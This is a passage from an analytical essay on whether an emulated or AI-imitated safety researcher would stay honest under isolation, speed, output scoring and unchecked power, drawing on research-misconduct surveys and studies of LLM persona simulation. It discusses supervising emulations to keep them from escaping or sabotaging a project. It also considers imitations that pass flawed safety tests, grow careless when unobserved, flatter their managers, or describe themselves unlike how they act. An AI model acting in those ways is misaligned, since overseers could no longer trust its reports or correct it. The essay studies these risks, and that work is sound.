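The laboratory may already have some of the evidence it needs. R reported embarrassing mistakes, and if nobody else was likely to find one of them, she behaved well under pressure by reporting it. One such report, added to the 100 clean ordinary observations in the original example, would raise her chance of behaving well under pressure from 0.55 to 0.71. Looking for more of these occasions would help the laboratory more than counting her uneventful years.

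## What would change in an emulated researcher's circumstances?

Even if R's copy were a perfect emulation, leaving only the transfer question, its circumstances would differ from R's. It would have fewer colleagues, run much faster than R's brain and know that it is a copy. It would depend on whoever runs the machine, be judged by a score, have unusual power over results and perhaps work beside other copies of itself. Nobody has lived under all these conditions at once, though people have experienced milder versions of several.

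### Wei Dai's human safety problems

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, reached a conclusion much like the situationists' by comparing people with machine learning systems, which may behave badly in conditions that differ from their training. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may be dangerous in an office. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of this fault. If AI gave people great power very quickly, or put them in very unfamiliar situations, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might "give essentially random answers".

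Issawiki quotes a comment that calls a human "safe" only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". In R's case, those tests were her ten years in an open laboratory.

Readers of Dai's posts disagreed about how serious the problem is. One thought the analogy with machines was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. This reader expected quick intuitions to fail badly in unfamiliar surroundings, but pointed out that people have used explicit reasoning to cope with a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. Dai answered that people might reason their way to the right conclusion if they had enough time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only a small fraction would. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but he noted that both can err in the same direction when someone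 wants a particular answer.

Another reader accepted that some situations make people behave badly and asked what the comparison with machines added. Dai replied that he used to think of human failures as bugs in rare cases, but the comparison had made him suspect that people behave sensibly in only a small fraction of possible situations.

The experiments on helping, obedience and cheating give that stronger claim limited support. Many of Milgram's participants behaved badly in a very strange situation, but their conduct wasn't random, since most followed orders. People reporting private dice rolls resist most of the temptation to lie. Dai himself has asked for empirical evidence of how large the problem is. He thinks good reasoning needs time and friendly people to talk to, and R's copy would have only the time.

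### Fewer colleagues and less scrutiny

The most relevant evidence on scrutiny comes from surveys in which researchers report their own misconduct. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) invited academic researchers across the Netherlands to answer an anonymous questionnaire about the previous three years, and 6,813 completed it. For the two most sensitive questions, they used a method that mixes chance into the answers, so that no single answer reveals what a respondent did. They estimate that 8.3% of respondents had made up or manipulated data at least once in that period.

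Lesser lapses were far more common. About half of respondents (51.3%) said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable research practices, such as keeping poor notes or citing selectively. The second most common practice, which 17% admitted to frequently, was saying too little in publications about a study's flaws and limitations. R's copy would do something very similar if it accepted the flawed test without comment.

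Gopalakrishna and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they thought reviewers were to detect questionable practices. With each standard deviation increase in that rating, the odds of having fabricated or falsified something (the probability of having done so divided by the probability of not having done so) were multiplied by about 0.62. If the perceived likelihood of detection caused the whole difference, lowering it by one standard deviation would raise the share of researchers who commit such misconduct from 8.3% to roughly 13%.

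There are good reasons to doubt that expecting to be caught kept researchers honest. A researcher who has faked data and got away with it has learned that reviewers miss things, so the misconduct may have shaped the expectation of detection. Respondents who thought reviewers would detect questionable practices also reported just as many of them as other respondents did (odds ratio 0.99). If fear of detection were keeping people honest, it should have discouraged those practices.

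Colleagues catch each other's mistakes and show each other what is normal. Dutch researchers who thought their peers followed scientific norms were somewhat less likely to engage frequently in questionable practices, with an odds ratio of 0.91 per standard deviation. Their own commitment to those norms had a slightly stronger association, at 0.88. R's copy would start with her commitment to the norms but would no longer see colleagues following them.

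Even the least supervised respondents in this survey had colleagues and went home in the evening. Prisoners in solitary confinement are much closer to the copy's isolation, but they don't face research decisions such as whether to report a faulty test.

### Living much faster

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Carl Shulman writes that if hardware improved a hundredfold, trustworthy emulations could do whatever a human development team can do, a hundred times as fast, apart from possible bottlenecks such as other computer programs.

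At that speed, if a colleague took an hour to answer the copy's question, the copy would wait more than four days of its own time. If a manager reviewed its work every month, it would experience about eight years between reviews. R's copy could therefore be isolated even if everyone in the laboratory wished it well.

The copy's speed also makes gradual decline harder to catch. Suppose that R, left to herself, would become slightly less careful each year as she got used to small omissions that had done no harm. Over ten years this might add up to a serious change, but her colleagues would have a decade to notice it. Her copy would live through those ten years in about 37 days. The large test of repeated dishonesty by Thielmann and colleagues found encouraging evidence of how steady people are, but it covered at most three years, or 11 days at the copy's speed, and its participants spent those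 years among other people.

A copy that runs faster than a human would not necessarily be hurried. Hurry depends on how much work has to fit into the time available, and a copy given an afternoon to check a test would have more than two weeks of its own time to do it. The seminarians who walked past the groaning man were late, and the copy would be under similar pressure only if its managers set targets that used up all the extra time. They might well do so, because speed is one of the main reasons to make an emulation.

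Emulations would also lose much of their speed waiting for human supervisors. Shulman noted this delay, and he expected early emulations to need supervision to prevent them from escaping or sabotaging the project. Suppose a project would take humans 100 days and they must do 1% of it themselves. Their part takes one day, and an emulation working a hundred times as fast does the rest in 0.99 days, so the project goes only about 50 times as fast. If humans must do 5%, it goes about 17 times as fast. Shulman argues that supervised emulations could still speed up research greatly, and these figures are consistent with that. But a laboratory could roughly double its speed by dropping the last 1% of human checks.

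### Knowing that one is a copy

R thinks of herself as a safety researcher, a role that calls for honest data. Her copy would remember being that person and know that its position is now different. The nearest human evidence is on what happens when people think about one of their roles instead of another.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) wanted to test the common claim that a bad business culture was behind the scandals in finance. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, with an average of 11.5 years in banking. They randomly assigned 61 to answer seven questions about their jobs and the other 67 to answer questions about matters such as how much television they watched. Each participant then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants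 were paid only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

The bankers who had answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with chance. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that about 26% of this group cheated. They found no significant effect when 133 people from other industries answered questions about their own jobs, or when 222 students answered questions about banking.

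Unlike the surveys, this experiment can support a causal claim, because the two groups of bankers differed only by chance and in the questions they answered. But the effect was modest and the sample was small. In a summary, the University of Zurich, where the researchers worked, warned against concluding that bankers are generally dishonest or that the whole industry has a bad culture.

Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the data can also be interpreted as showing that the bankers who thought about their jobs acted as their profession required. This interpretation might make the bankers look better, but it isn't reassuring about R's copy, because a copy that came to believe its job required speed could let a flawed result through and think it was being professional.

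Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* reports that, in an earlier study by Maréchal and colleagues, prison inmates were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing game when the researchers reminded them of their criminal past.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) did not replicate the result for bankers. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, they ran the same task with 1,282 people in five groups on three continents. The bankers showed some dishonesty, but those who had been thinking about work were not significantly more dishonest than the other bankers. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* lists this as a failed replication.

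The later study was an imperfect test of the original claim because banks could choose whether to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to participate. Banks that doubted their own culture had a reason to refuse. The two sets of results are compatible if thinking about a job makes people less honest only where the job has bad norms, but we would also expect them if the original effect was partly due to chance.

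It would therefore be a mistake to predict that knowing what it is will make R's copy cheat. In the original experiment, roughly three-quarters of the bankers who had been thinking about work apparently did not cheat. But copies, unlike bankers, would have no established profession. R's copy would have to learn what its role demands from how the laboratory treats it. It would also be aware of that role all the time, whereas the bankers had only answered seven questions about their work.

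### Dependence on whoever runs the machine

The people who run an emulation could pause, alter or delete it, and unlike R, it could not leave. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed even though they were free to walk out, so a copy that could not leave might find it very hard to tell its managers that a test they want to use is worthless.

Scientists who rely on grants also depend on other people for their livelihood. In the Dutch survey, pressure from dependence on funding had almost no association with frequent questionable practices (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.08), so a large association is unlikely within the ordinary range of academic life. The estimate for fabrication and falsification is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. But a scientist who loses a grant does not stop existing, so even the clear result is only weak evidence about an emulated researcher.

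How fairly the operator treats the copy may matter more. Dutch researchers who thought their institutions had fair procedures and distributed rewards fairly were less likely to report often engaging in questionable practices (odds ratio 0.91 per standard deviation). *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes another survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists, which suggested that feeling unjustly treated may contribute to such practices. Wyeth warned that emulations that work constantly for no reward might rebel, but resentment could also make them careless, which would be harder to notice.

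An operator could also make a copy less trustworthy by altering it. Shulman thought the first useful emulations might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whose makers had gradually altered them, often in novel ways, to improve their performance, rather than faithful copies of people chosen for their stability, loyalties and ethics. A business or state that waited for more trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, so the longer the wait, the more likely someone would use untrustworthy ones.

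If a laboratory changed R's copy in this way, it could no longer assume that the copy would act as R would. The changes would probably also favor output over care, because output is easier to measure.

### Working for a score

R's laboratory scores her copy on output, and a low score might have worse consequences for the copy than losing a bonus. The human counterpart is pressure to publish. In the Dutch survey, each additional standard deviation of publication pressure multiplied the odds of frequent questionable practices by 1.22 (confidence interval 1.14 to 1.30). From the overall rate of 51.3%, that is an increase to about 56%. The odds ratio for fabrication and falsification was 1.09 (0.75 to 1.59), so the survey doesn't establish whether pressure is related to outright fraud.

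Schneider, Allum and colleagues surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries for *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (2024). Nine out of ten admitted using at least one questionable practice in recent publications. Most did not use any particular practice routinely, since the average rate of repeated use was roughly a third of the share who had used the practice at all. Among the features of the research system they examined, perceived pressure was the strongest predictor of how often researchers used these practices.

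Conscientious people, and to a lesser degree agreeable people, also reported questionable practices less often. So the respondents' personalities mattered as well as their circumstances, which fits the experiments better than an extreme version of either view. A laboratory therefore has some reason to prefer a conscientious researcher, but also to worry about how the score will affect her copy.

None of these surveys establishes that pressure causes misconduct. Ambitious people may both choose competitive fields and cut more corners. Someone who has cut corners may also blame pressure afterwards because that is more comfortable than admitting laziness. Response rates were low, at about a fifth in Denmark, a similar share in the Dutch institutions where the rate could be calculated, and just 4% in the other four countries. People with something to hide may have been the least willing to answer.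 *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* notes that studies of how researchers' conduct responds to pressures and incentives are rare.

In the survey behind *The culture of scientific research*, 26% of respondents said they had felt tempted or under pressure to compromise on research integrity. The figure was 33% among those under 35 and 21% among older respondents. The survey collected no evidence of whether they then did so.

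Cohn and colleagues concluded that reminders of competitive pay probably did not explain the cheating in the bank experiment. A small piece of evidence for this is that thinking about work had much the same effect on support staff as on traders and others in the bank's core business, where competitive pay was more common.

The surveys make it more likely than not that a strict output score would make the copy somewhat less careful. Pressure was clearly associated with questionable practices, which people can excuse to themselves, so the copy would probably lapse in similar ways, for example by accepting a flawed test. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a copy that believed a low score would end its existence would be under far more pressure than any respondent in Amsterdam or Aarhus.

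### Power over results that nobody can check

If the laboratory can't check the copy's tests, the copy has the power to decide which systems count as safe. According to a comment quoted on Issawiki, people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and this friendliness "often breaks down when the human acquires a lot of power". If so, a faithful imitation of a friendly person would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself.

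This plausibly describes much of political history, but few people try to become dictators, so dictators are a poor guide to the average person. Senior academics are a less extreme comparison. In the Dutch survey, 48.9% of associate and full professors reported frequent questionable practices, compared with 52.5% of doctoral candidates and junior researchers, and the estimated rate of fabrication or falsification was 8.9% in both groups. Schneider and colleagues likewise found that people with longer academic careers reported questionable practices less often.

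So there is no sign that ordinary seniority makes researchers less careful. But most professors gain their influence gradually, and reviewers still read their papers. Researchers who behaved worst may also have lost their jobs before becoming professors. R's copy would receive its power all at once, and Dai thinks people's moral development may not keep up with such rapid change.

The copy's temptation would also differ from a dictator's. It would gain nothing from ruling anyone, and its power would mostly be that other people couldn't contradict it. Someone in that position could become careless without becoming greedy, because they would no longer see their mistakes have consequences.

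### Many copies at once

Using several reviewers can compensate for the unreliability of each one when their mistakes are independent. If each of ten such human reviewers has a 0.2 probability of passing a flawed result, the probability that all ten pass it is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million.

Ten copies of R would not be independent. If they are identical, work in identical circumstances and run without randomness, they will all reach the same decision about any given fault. If one copy passes one in five flawed results, the other nine will pass the same ones, so adding them will not reduce the number that get through.

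Emulations might not run identically each time. Small random differences could lead one copy to recheck a number that the others skipped. How much this helps depends on whether the randomness affects the decision that matters. Suppose R has a blind spot that covers 20% of faults, and that each copy passes those faults 90% of the time and all other faults 2.5% of the time. A single copy still passes 20% of flawed results, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. But the probability that all ten copies pass a flawed result is now close to 0.2 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 7%.

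| Ten reviewers | One reviewer passes a flawed result | All ten pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.2 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Copies with a shared blind spot and some random variation | 0.2 | About 1 in 14 |
| Identical copies with no variation | 0.2 | 1 in 5 |

R's copies would do as well as the independent reviewers if every fault were equally hard for R to catch and each copy missed faults at random. The danger is that the copies will miss the same faults because of something they share, which includes their circumstances as well as their minds. If being scored on output makes R careless late in a long task, it will make all of her copies careless at the same point.

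The figure of one in ten million overstates how reliable human reviewers are, because real reviewers are never fully independent. They have often had the same training, and ten people under the same deadline may all give way to it. But they would still differ in their habits and fears. Copying one person removes even that variety, however well the laboratory chose her.

Identical copies also succeed together. In the example with no variation, all ten catch the fault four times out of five. This would be a good trade-off for work in which errors do little harm and are easy to undo, but a safety case is meant to prevent errors that are serious or hard to undo.

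The presence of other copies might also affect how each copy behaves. Bystanders are less likely to act when others are present, and a copy that knew nine others were checking the same test might feel less responsible for it. But it would have an unusually good reason not to leave the job to the others, since it could work out that they would be tempted to do the same.

### Changes that could help

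Some of these differences could make R's copy more careful than R was. She got tired, had a career to protect and could not take a week off in the middle of a project. A copy running at a hundred times human speed could rest for a full week in less than two hours of real time. The laboratory could also save the copy's state when it was fresh and start each new task from there, so it never faced an important decision exhausted.

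Rest might not make an emulated researcher much more honest. In the Dutch survey, work pressure was only weakly associated with questionable practices, less strongly than publication pressure was, and it was not clearly related to fabrication or falsification. Fatigue could still cause ordinary oversights, which the survey was not designed to count.

Freedom from career fears looks more promising. Doctoral candidates and junior researchers were somewhat more likely to engage in frequent questionable practices than postdocs and assistant professors, and Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that newcomers may be less willing to admit errors where people cannot discuss mistakes openly. A copy with no job to lose and no reputation among its peers could report an embarrassing fault with little harm to itself. But it would lose that freedom if the laboratory made its survival depend on its score.

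The copy might be under closer observation than R ever was. An operator could record everything it did, and perhaps its simulated brain activity as well. Humans could read only a tiny part of the record, but if the copy couldn't tell which part they would read, it would always have some reason to expect any misconduct to be discovered.

Starting each task from a saved state would also keep the copy's standards from gradually slipping, because the copy would never accumulate years of small compromises. But it would also forget its mistakes. R became careful partly by making errors and living with them, and a copy that restarted for each task could repeat the same error for as long as the laboratory ran it.

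## Would an AI imitation react to new circumstances as the person would?

Even if the laboratory somehow learned that R herself would stay careful in solitary, fast work scored on output, it would still need to know whether her copy would do the same, which is the fidelity question. For an emulation, the answer depends on how much of her brain the makers reproduce. For a trained imitation, it depends on whether a model can learn from records of R in one kind of circumstance how she would react in another. There is some evidence about this, because researchers have built trained imitations of more than 3,000 ordinary people.

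### Complete and partial emulations

A complete emulation would by definition keep R's if-then profile, including any parts nobody knows about. But the first emulations might be partial. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may be the easiest part to emulate because its structure is relatively uniform. Checking whether an emulation can solve problems is also easier than checking whether it feels angry or ashamed at the right times. A laboratory in a hurry might therefore stop once the emulation could do R's research.

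The missing parts could be the ones that restrained her. Perhaps R feels uneasy when she is about to sign off on something doubtful, and the unease makes her go back and check. An emulation that lacked this unease could notice the same fault and feel nothing about letting it through, and no test of research skill would reveal the difference. Leaving something out could also help, since an emulation that felt no fear might care less about a low score. But R's good record came from her whole brain, so it is weak evidence of how only part of it would behave.

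### Why matching old records is not enough

The makers of a trained imitation can check it against decisions that R has already made, but nearly all of those come from ordinary days in an open laboratory. Suppose they have records of 10,000 decisions, 50 of which she made alone and under pressure, and the imitation matches her in 99% of the total. The 100 mismatches could include all 50 of the decisions that most resemble its new job. If the records contain no such decisions, even an imitation that matches every recorded decision could differ from R arbitrarily often in the new job.

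Suppose next that R would act well in 80% of cases in the new work, and that the laboratory somehow knew the imitation would match her in 85% of all those cases. The imitation would act well in only 65% of cases if R would have acted well in all of the 15% where they differ, and in 95% if she would have acted badly in all of them.

In general, if R acts well in a share *a* of cases and the imitation matches her in a share *m*, and *a* + *m* is at least 1, then the share of cases in which the imitation acts well is between *a* + *m* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *m*|. If its mismatches are independent of whether R acts well, that share is *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

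| R acts well | Imitation matches R | Imitation acts well (possible range) | Imitation acts well if mismatches are unrelated to her conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 50% to 90% | 62% |
| 80% | 85% | 65% to 95% | 71% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% to 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 85% | 80% to 90% | 81.5% |

In the last row, R makes so few mistakes that fewer than half of the imitation's departures from her could be improvements, so the imitation must do worse than she does.

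An imitation built with no information about R would match her in 80% of cases if it always acted well, so a match of 85% is only five percentage points better. Any figure for how closely an imitation matches a person therefore needs a baseline, which is the score a model could get with little information about that person.

### Imitating what people think

The most detailed test of imitations of individuals is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who revised it in 2026 using the model Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and views on society. Participants also completed a personality questionnaire, played games for money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey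 of American attitudes. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games.

To imitate a participant, the researchers gave the model that person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to respond as the person would. They left out the answers it had to predict. For comparison, they made other imitations from demographic details alone, such as age, gender, race and political views.

| What the imitation had to predict | From demographic details | From interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
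|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (share of answers that match) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in games (average error on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The imitations did well on attitudes. Choosing the sample's most common answer to every question would have matched people 59.3% of the time, so demographic details added almost nothing. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

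Some of this success came from finding answers that people had already given or implied in their interviews. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. R's records would support many such inferences about her opinions, but perhaps few about how she would act in a job unlike any she has had.

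Researchers who call such imitations "digital twins" have found much weaker results with unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Twins running on GPT-4.1 had to predict their responses.

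Peng and colleagues scored each of the twins' answers by how close it came to the person's own. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of answers about someone's personality, preferences and thinking therefore improved accuracy very little.

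They helped more with predicting who would answer higher or lower than other people. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts and 0.08 with no personal information. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but no version exceeded 0.23.

On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues found the opposite in a similar check with 200 participants. Their best imitations matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those of the model without personal information 64% of the time. The newer model may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Park and colleagues tested the imitations on standard attitude questions, while Peng and colleagues used new studies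 on a wide range of subjects.

Results from Germany fit the second explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) imitated 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested the imitations on 183 questions held back from the same survey. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. The best accuracy was 78.8%, again measured by closeness. The two studies used different people and models, so we can't attribute the gap to the questions alone. But a model should predict someone's answers to a survey better when it has seen her answers to the rest of it.

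The laboratory has ten years of R's code, messages and reviews, far more than any of these researchers had about anyone. More records of the usual kind probably would not make up for the lack of relevant ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that additional survey answers improved the imitations less and less. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, the accuracy of imitations made from interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

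### Imitating what people do

The games in Park and colleagues' research come closer to measuring conduct. Participants played for real money, deciding in one game how to divide money with someone else and in others whether to trust each other or cooperate. Their choices were fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two occasions, so an imitation had something about each person to learn.

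The interviews and surveys did not help. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no imitation made by prompting did clearly better. Imitations that used surveys, with or without interviews, tracked differences between people slightly less closely than those based on demographic details. Another model, trained on other participants' responses, including their choices in these games, reduced the error to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

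Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people understand themselves without showing how they act on their values under different incentives. They cite research in which a chance to improve one's reputation increased generosity more among relatively selfish people than among others. The laboratory has a similar difficulty with R. She could sincerely tell an interviewer that honest data matters to her, but the interview might still not show how much of her honesty depends on what her colleagues think of her.

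The imitations also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. If R's imitation had this tendency, an output score might influence it more than it would influence her. But the model that Park and colleagues trained on people's responses had the opposite bias and contributed too much to others. The bias therefore depends on how developers make the imitation and is a poor guide to R.

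Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on a much wider range of behavior, using almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Giving a model a person's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores made practically no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses. The standardized effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Most of this information was brief, so the result does not rule out that a long record would help.

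Their main finding is that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, consistently made models worse at predicting human behavior. In the Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The effect is still modest, but it is a problem for the laboratory because an imitation that is supposed to do R's research would probably need a model with extensive post-training, and that training favors correct answers over the answers a particular person would give.

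Developers may be able to avoid this. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, and it predicted behavior better even in new kinds of task. But when Peng and colleagues based their twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1, so being good at predicting people in general apparently does not make a model good at imitating a particular person.

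### Imitations when the situation changes

These results mostly concern how well an imitation predicts someone's response in one situation, but the laboratory needs to know how well it predicts changes in her responses when the situation changes.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence from five experiments, each comparing two conditions, in which both their participants and the imitations took part. One examined how blame depends on whether a person seems to have acted intentionally. The imitations usually got the relative sizes of the effects right, with a correlation of 0.92 between their effects and the human ones, but they reacted far too strongly. In the median experiment, the change of condition affected imitations made from interviews and surveys 4.9 times as much as it affected people, and imitations made from demographic details 8.2 times as much.

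If this held for R's job, her imitation might become much more careless than she would when nobody was checking. Or it might become more careful, if it exaggerated how responsible a person feels when working alone. Both are only possibilities, because there were only five experiments. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show whether any particular imitation changed as its original did.

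Imitations may also react correctly to a situation only because psychologists have written about it. People tend to keep whichever option someone has already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one designed to reveal it. The model had probably encountered the published results in training. Similarly, an imitation that obeyed orders in a copy of Milgram's laboratory might only be repeating a famous result. Nobody has ever done the job planned for R's copy, so there are no published results on how people like R behave in it.

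Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, examined more directly what happens when the rules change. They used records of people playing economic games to write short profiles of behavior, then gave the profiles to a model and asked it to simulate games with different rules and players. Encouragingly, profiles that described a single, well-chosen feature of behavior improved the predictions under the new rules. Adding more features brought no clear benefit.

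The improvement depended on the new game being of the same type. When Na and colleagues used profiles from one type of game to simulate another, such as bargaining instead of contributing to a shared fund, the gains were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no profile. The laboratory would have to decide whether moving from open to solitary research resembles a change of rules or a switch to another type of game. Even then, the results would only be indirect evidence about R's imitation, because Na and colleagues predicted how groups would behave and did not follow the same person from one game to another.

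### How sensitive the underlying models are

A trained imitation consists of a model and whatever its makers add about the person. If the model has its own ways of reacting to circumstances, the imitation may have them too.

Situationism inspired one test of this. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected short stories and images with no bearing on any moral choice, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They inserted these ahead of moral questions. Some of the questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. They tested three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and one much larger model, GPT-4.1.

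Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-3B, where these stories reduced the probability of the moral choice in easy cases by more than 30% on average. But that figure overstates the effect of unpleasantness, because neutral and pleasant stories also made this model do worse. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop in any model was somewhat more than 10%.

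GPT-4.1 was steadier. Unpleasant stories affected some of its choices, but they did not significantly change how it judged other people's everyday actions, or make it choose the moral option less often in difficult cases than it did with no story. Images had weaker effects than stories in the two small models Shaw and colleagues tested with both. A laboratory would build R's imitation on a more capable model than one the size of Llama-3.2-3B, so the 30% figure is not a reasonable estimate of how her imitation would behave. But one larger model is not enough to show that capable models are generally steady.

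The dime experiment has replicated poorly, which casts doubt on whether trivial influences affect people's behavior. If R would hardly notice a bad smell but her imitation became less honest after reading about one, the imitation would be less faithful to her because it behaved as some situationists expect people to.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers more substantial circumstances, with six locations and six life events, including divorce and job loss. The researchers told a model that it was in one of these situations and gave it a personality questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, along with AutoGen and CAMEL, two systems that turn a model into an agent that can carry out multi-step tasks.

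Repeated tests in neutral conditions gave nearly the same scores. When the situation changed, some of Gemini's scores rose by as much as 10 points, and some of Claude's rose by more than 7 when the setting was a bar. GPT-4o-mini's scores usually changed less, but when Yu and colleagues ran AutoGen on GPT-4o-mini, its score for conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The software around a model can therefore greatly change how it reacts. A laboratory that tested R's imitation in conversation could not assume that the results would hold once the imitation was working inside an agent system.

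Yu and colleagues told the models to consider the situation when answering, which could easily have suggested that their answers should change. Le Texier criticized the Stanford prison experiment partly for giving participants similar cues. Yu and colleagues also conclude that ordinary models changed less than people do, but this comparison is hard to trust because the numbers may not be on the same scale. They report average changes of 0.3 to 0.8 for people and less than 0.1 for models, even though some models' scores changed by several points.

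### Broad and narrow tendencies inside models

Two studies examined models' internal workings instead of relying on their answers. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for internal features associated with each of five broad personality traits. The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active for 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious behavior, but for only 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite. Rewording the descriptions hardly changed this. Strengthening or weakening a feature shifted the model's responses in the expected direction across a separate and varied set of situations.

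This is evidence against the view that a model's conduct is just a set of separate reactions to prompts. If developers could find the feature that corresponds to R's carefulness and hold it at the right level, the imitation of her might remain careful in situations that her records don't cover. But the experiment tested what happens when researchers change a feature from outside, not whether the feature stays at the same level when the situation changes and nobody intervenes.

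Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, found more situation-dependence in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They instructed the models to express opposite sides of a trait while answering questions on 30 topics, and recorded which internal units responded differently. The set of units varied so much by topic that two topics within one trait could differ as much as two traits, but questions on the same topic tended to produce similar activity. Wei and colleagues compare this pattern to the if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda described in people.

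The resemblance is suggestive at best. The evidence that questions on the same topic cluster comes from a statistical method designed to find whatever best separates groups the researcher has already labeled. Questions on one topic also share vocabulary, which could produce similar activity without any stable personality. A change of topic is also very different from losing one's colleagues. The two studies are compatible, since a model could have a broad feature for conscientiousness and still use different units to express it on different subjects.

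### Self-descriptions and drift

A laboratory could not rely on asking R's imitation what it would do with a flawed test, because models' answers to such questions have not reliably predicted their behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models gave stable descriptions of their own personalities, but these descriptions did not consistently predict their behavior in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-descriptions with their choices in scenarios written to match the same statements closely, and still found large discrepancies.

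Broad traits predict single acts only weakly in people too, so part of the problem may be asking about personality at all. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at about 0.40 across three kinds of task, which is within the usual range for humans. Questions about broad traits predicted essentially nothing. With a fourth task on implicit bias included, the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

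The more important test put the questions and the task in separate conversations, so that a model could not see its earlier answers. For most models, the link then largely disappeared. It survived to some extent for implicit bias and for honesty (measured by the confidence models expressed in their answers), but collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people to please them. Giving a model a persona made its self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not make its behavior match them.

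R's imitation would be most misleading if it gave the same admirable answer about flawed tests every time someone asked, because that is how R talks, while its conduct depended on its immediate situation. An imitation prone to sycophancy might also resist its managers less than R would.

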